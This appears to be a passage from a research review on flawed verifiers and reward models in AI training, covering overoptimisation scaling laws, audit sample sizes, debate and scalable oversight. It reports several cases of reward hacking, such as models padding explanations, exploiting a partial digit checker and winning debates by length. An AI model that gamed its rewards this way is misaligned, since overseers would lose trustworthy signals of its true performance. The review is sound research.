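Agreement rates can expose an unreliable rule, but not a blind spot that all the rules share.

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) proves a similar result for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which an automatic verifier decides whether each answer earns a reward. Suppose a developer keeps a complete record of the training run, including every prompt, answer and verdict, and the model's internal numbers at each step. Training responds only to the verdicts, so it would produce the same records with the same probabilities whether every accepted answer was correct or some were wrong. An alarm based on the record would therefore go off equally often in both cases.

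We can know that some accepted answers are wrong without knowing which ones. For any accepted answer, a method that judges it from the record alone must be wrong at least half the time in one of the situations that fit the record. An automatic correction based on the record also can't guarantee fewer accepted errors without losing correct answers. If the correct answers and the accepted errors were swapped, the record would be the same, and a correction that helped before would then do harm.

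The proof assumes that the developer has no information about correctness beyond the verdicts, but real teams usually have some. They may know that two answers can't both be true, have a second verifier that uses different evidence, or read some of the answers themselves. The second premise therefore holds for errors on which the rules disagree. For errors the rules share, a team needs outside information, though sometimes only a little.

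### Learning the intent

A pretrained model may already have learned enough about the task to be more accurate than the imperfect labels it is trained on. In the weak-to-strong experiments of Burns and colleagues, student models usually did better than their teachers but also copied some of the teachers' mistakes.

Even correct labels can fit more than one intention. Future of Life Institute's *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk* gives the example of a classifier trained on pictures of house cats and dogs. The labels fit both "cats of every kind" and "house cats only", so they don't determine how the classifier should label a lion. More pictures of house cats and dogs wouldn't help. The article proposes a classifier that reports such cases as ambiguous. A person could then settle the question with a few labelled pictures of wild cats.

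A harder ambiguity is between the right answer and the answer a human labeller would give. The two are identical when the labeller is right, so those labels can't separate them, and training on the labels rewards imitation when the labeller is wrong. Burns and colleagues warn that future models may represent human behaviour clearly, which might make human errors easier for them to imitate than a small model's errors were for the students in the experiments. The third premise is most plausible when the errors are irregular and the model has already learned the task. If the errors follow a pattern the model can predict, it may learn them too.

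### Rewards that change the behaviour they measure

Suppose a checker judges 10,000 stored answers and wrongly accepts 100. A classifier trained on these labels may copy some of the mistakes, but the dataset will still contain 100 wrong labels when training ends.

In reinforcement learning, the model writes new answers after each update, so the share of errors can change. Suppose that at first the checker accepts the 30% of answers that are correct and another 1% that are wrong. If training made every accepted answer more likely by the same factor, the ratio of correct to wrong answers among those accepted would stay at 30 to 1, so about 3% of them would be wrong. But if the accepted errors are easier to produce than correct answers, training can shift the model towards them.

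Moya and colleagues work out when the wrong share of accepted answers grows. In a simplified model of training with a fixed verifier, it grows whenever

(s_H − s_G) · (s_G − s_N) + q‖s_H − s_G‖² > 0

Here q is the share of accepted answers that are wrong. The vectors s_G, s_H and s_N are the directions of parameter change that make correct answers, accepted errors and rejected answers, respectively, more likely. The first term is positive if changes that favour correct answers over rejected ones also tend to favour accepted errors over correct answers. The second term is never negative and grows with q, so accepted errors can spread faster as they become more common. In simulations, correctness rose along with the reward when q started at 10%, rose and then fell when q started at 30%, and fell throughout when q started at 50%.

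The team also trained a small language model to replace the digits in a sequence. The verifier checked only the last two digits, and each prompt included a hint in which only those two were right. After training, the verifier accepted 99.4% of the model's answers, but only 2.2% were correct. The two figures can diverge this much, but the hint made cheating unusually easy, so the experiment doesn't show how large the gap usually is.

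Goodhart's law describes the general pattern: a measure becomes less trustworthy once people start aiming for it. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect for language models. Human judgements would have cost too much, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters played the part of the people. The team trained smaller reward models on its preferences and optimised answers against the smaller ones. As optimisation continued, the large model's score rose and then fell. If the smaller model simply picks the best of n answers, the large model's score follows

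R(d) = d(α − βd)

and under reinforcement learning it follows

R(d) = d(α − β log d)

where d is the square root of a standard measure of how far the answers have moved from the original model's. The number α reflects the early benefit of optimisation, and β reflects the harm that builds up. In the first formula, the score peaks at d = α/2β and is back where it started at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using data for up to 1,000 answers per prompt, then confirmed it with up to 60,000.

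A reward can become useless even if true performance doesn't fall. *Better Call Reward* (2026) trained a legal reasoning model on a reward for surface features of its answers. The reward rose from −0.5 to 1.7, while a measure of true performance stayed close to zero.

Some errors in a reward do much more damage than others. Gao and colleagues show that if the reward equals the true score plus independent random noise, and both follow a bell curve, the real share of any apparent gain is

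(variance of the true score) / (variance of the true score + variance of the noise)

With equal variances, half of the gain is real. This kind of noise wastes effort but never lowers the true score, so the decline in the experiments must have had another cause.

Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) compared different faults directly in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*. They trained a model to explain why a program had allowed or blocked a request. Each request had ten features, such as the user's role, and the team could calculate exactly which ones had determined the decision. A good explanation cited those features and no others. The model scored 0.731 before the team trained it against one of several verifiers. Where the table gives two scores, they come from two training runs.

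| Verifier | True score after training |
|---|---|
| Exact | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Uses an outdated policy with one rule missing | 0.875, 0.840 |
| Misreads 5% of features at random | 0.821 |
| Misreads 15% of features at random | 0.678, 0.648 |
| Checks the decision but not the reasons | 0.714 |
| Checks only that the cited features are enough to determine the decision | 0.667, 0.639 |

The last verifier ignored irrelevant features, so the model learned to pad its explanations. In one late example, it cited eight features when three were enough. In the first run, the verifier's score rose to 0.940 while the true score fell.

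The outdated policy did little harm because the verifier still ranked good explanations above bad ones, and training depends mostly on the ranking. A gap in the rules is therefore not always dangerous. Random errors did harm when they were common, since misreading each of ten features 15% of the time affects about 80% of explanations. At the same rate of ranking mistakes, verifiers that scored too generously did 2.3 times as much damage as those that scored too harshly. Arunkumar and colleagues recommend measuring ranking mistakes on test cases with known scores before training, and choosing the harsher verifier when in doubt. The padding appeared again when they repeated the experiment with other software and models, but the damage was less than half as large.

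More human feedback makes a reward harder to exploit, but the benefit grows slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove for a simplified model that the true gain is at most

σ√(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where M is the number of human comparisons between answers, K is the permitted distance from the original model, σ is the spread in the quality of answers, and p is the chance that a given answer is relevant to a given prompt. When K is the smaller term, the developer can optimise harder. Once K exceeds the other term, the feedback can't support any further gain, and more optimisation risks doing harm.

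The gain therefore grows roughly with the square root of log M, so doubling the gain means raising M to the fourth power, for example from 1,000 comparisons to a trillion. Aouad and colleagues tested this formula with 600 to 300,000 comparisons, again using a large reward model in place of people, and it fitted the results closely. For their smallest model, a gain proportional to log M fitted about as well, so the exact formula is less certain than the finding that growth is slow.

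It is less clear whether more capable models exploit rewards more. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) cites one study in which more capable agents often achieved higher rewards but lower true performance, and another in which a model with 6.9 billion parameters over-optimised less than one with 1 billion. Gao and colleagues found that the true scores of models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same distance.

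A developer could accept that the reward has flaws and stop training before they matter. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, a penalty for moving away from the original model had the same effect as stopping early. But without correct answers, nobody can see when the true score peaks. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) raise this problem in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a Google DeepMind study. When they trained a Gemini model on mathematics problems with a weaker Gemini model as the judge, the reward kept rising after accuracy had begun to fall.

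They then had the model also act as a critic that tries to persuade the judge that an answer is wrong. Accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% with a reward based on correct answers. It also took much longer to fall, though this may be partly because the debate runs trained more slowly, at a quarter of the learning rate. In early tests, the critic learned to win almost every debate by writing at length, so the team limited its replies to 150 words. The fourth premise is thus reasonable for a fixed dataset, but a developer who uses rules as a reward should assume it is false until tests show otherwise.

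### How many cases people would have to check

If a system fails in a fraction p of cases and people check n randomly chosen cases, the chance that they find no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ, or about e^(−np). This falls to 5% when np is about 3. So if they find no failures, they can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n.

| Failure rate to rule out | Cases to check | Time at ten seconds each | Time at ten minutes each |
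|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 50 minutes | 50 hours |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 8 hours | 500 hours |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 83 hours | 5,000 hours |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 3,000,000 | 8,300 hours | 500,000 hours |

The 5,000 hours of checking would take one person almost three years of full-time work. Even then, a system that handles a million requests a day could fail nearly 100 times a day. If the checkers found a single failure, they would need about 47,000 cases, not 30,000, to support the same claim. They would also have to start again after a major update, because the calculation covers only the system and the kinds of request they sampled.

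The table assumes that people recognise every failure they see. If they notice only half, they have to check twice as many cases. If they can't recognise a certain kind of failure, no sample is large enough to reveal it. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) notes that as models develop, it will become harder both to supervise them and to tell whether the supervision has worked.

Rules can greatly reduce the number of cases a team has to check to find a failure. Suppose one case in 10,000 is a failure, and a rule flags 1% of all cases, including 90% of the failures. Then 0.9% of the flagged cases are failures, and checking about 330 of them gives a 95% chance of finding at least one. But only about one in 99,000 of the unflagged cases is a failure, so the team would have to check almost 300,000 of those for the same chance of finding one. The team would also need to check unflagged cases to know that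 the rule catches 90% of failures.

AI can also help the checkers. In Bowman and colleagues' experiments, people who could chat with an unreliable language model did substantially better than the model alone and better than they did on their own. This is encouraging, but the researchers could measure the improvement only because the tasks had known answers. *What Is AI Safety?* describes the hope that methods that succeed on such tasks will also work where no expert exists.

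According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), there is no documented case of a leading AI company using such scalable oversight methods in production, and no known literature on how to extend human oversight to very large volumes of AI output, such as the code and experiments from automated research. People can therefore check for common failures they can recognise, but the fifth premise is doubtful for rare failures and for work they don't understand.

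### Rules, feedback and mixtures

The main alternative to fixed rules is for people to judge what the system does and train it on their judgements. A developer can also combine the two.

| Approach | Main costs | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Rules fixed in advance | Expert time to write and test the rules, but little for each further case | Behaviour that the writers didn't foresee, and errors that all the rules share |
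| Feedback on observed behaviour | Human judgements, which people have to renew as the system changes | Rare behaviour, and mistakes that look convincing |
| Rules with human audits | Writing the rules, plus a steady supply of careful judgements | Failures too rare for the audits to catch, or too subtle for the auditors |

Feedback lets people respond to things they hadn't thought of, so Shankar and colleagues argue that people should refine their criteria while they grade outputs. But feedback is an imperfect measure. *The Veto Variable* (2026) summarises an earlier survey by Casper and colleagues, which regards several of its problems as fundamental: human feedback is sparse, evaluators are inconsistent and often not experts, and the reward model learns from only a small range of behaviour. Collecting new feedback and retraining the reward model slows over-optimisation, but each round helps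 less than the one before, according to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026).

Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, argue that simple measures can lead to bad behaviour and that human judgement fails when a task is too complicated to evaluate directly. They instead propose building a training signal for a hard problem from solutions to easier parts of it. Kenton and colleagues favour debate over continually updating the reward model. They think debate has a better chance of working as models improve, because the model's own abilities help the judge. Both proposals still rely on a judge, whether a person or a model, to decide the smaller questions correctly.

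Amodei and colleagues originally proposed combining frequent, easily collected signals with occasional careful evaluation. They expected this to encourage openness in the agent, because if the occasional evaluation determines its reward, hiding a mess only makes the frequent signals less useful to it.

Mixing weak labels with correct ones works better if people label informative cases. Mallen and Belrose tried giving correct labels to the examples on which a model was least certain after training on weak labels. With a budget of $257, this raised accuracy from 77% to 79%, a difference within the margin of error. Labelling only uncertain cases can also miss errors, because a model that has learned to exploit a rule may be confident in its wrong answers.

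Moya and colleagues' correction uses audits of accepted answers, which avoids this problem if the team picks the answers to audit at random. Whenever an audit finds a wrong answer, the method adjusts the model to make that answer less likely, leaving out any part of the adjustment that would change how fast the acceptance rate is rising. The analysis assumes that the verifier accepts every correct answer, so if accepted errors become rarer and the acceptance rate doesn't fall, correct answers must become more common.

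On the digit task, auditing every accepted answer raised accuracy from 2.2% to 97.2%, and auditing a random quarter raised it to 95.2%. The mathematical guarantee assumes that the audits cover all the accepted errors, so only the experiment supports the result for a quarter. If a model wrote a million accepted answers during training, auditing a quarter would mean checking 250,000. A computer can check a string of digits instantly, but experts spending ten minutes on each answer would need more than 40,000 hours.
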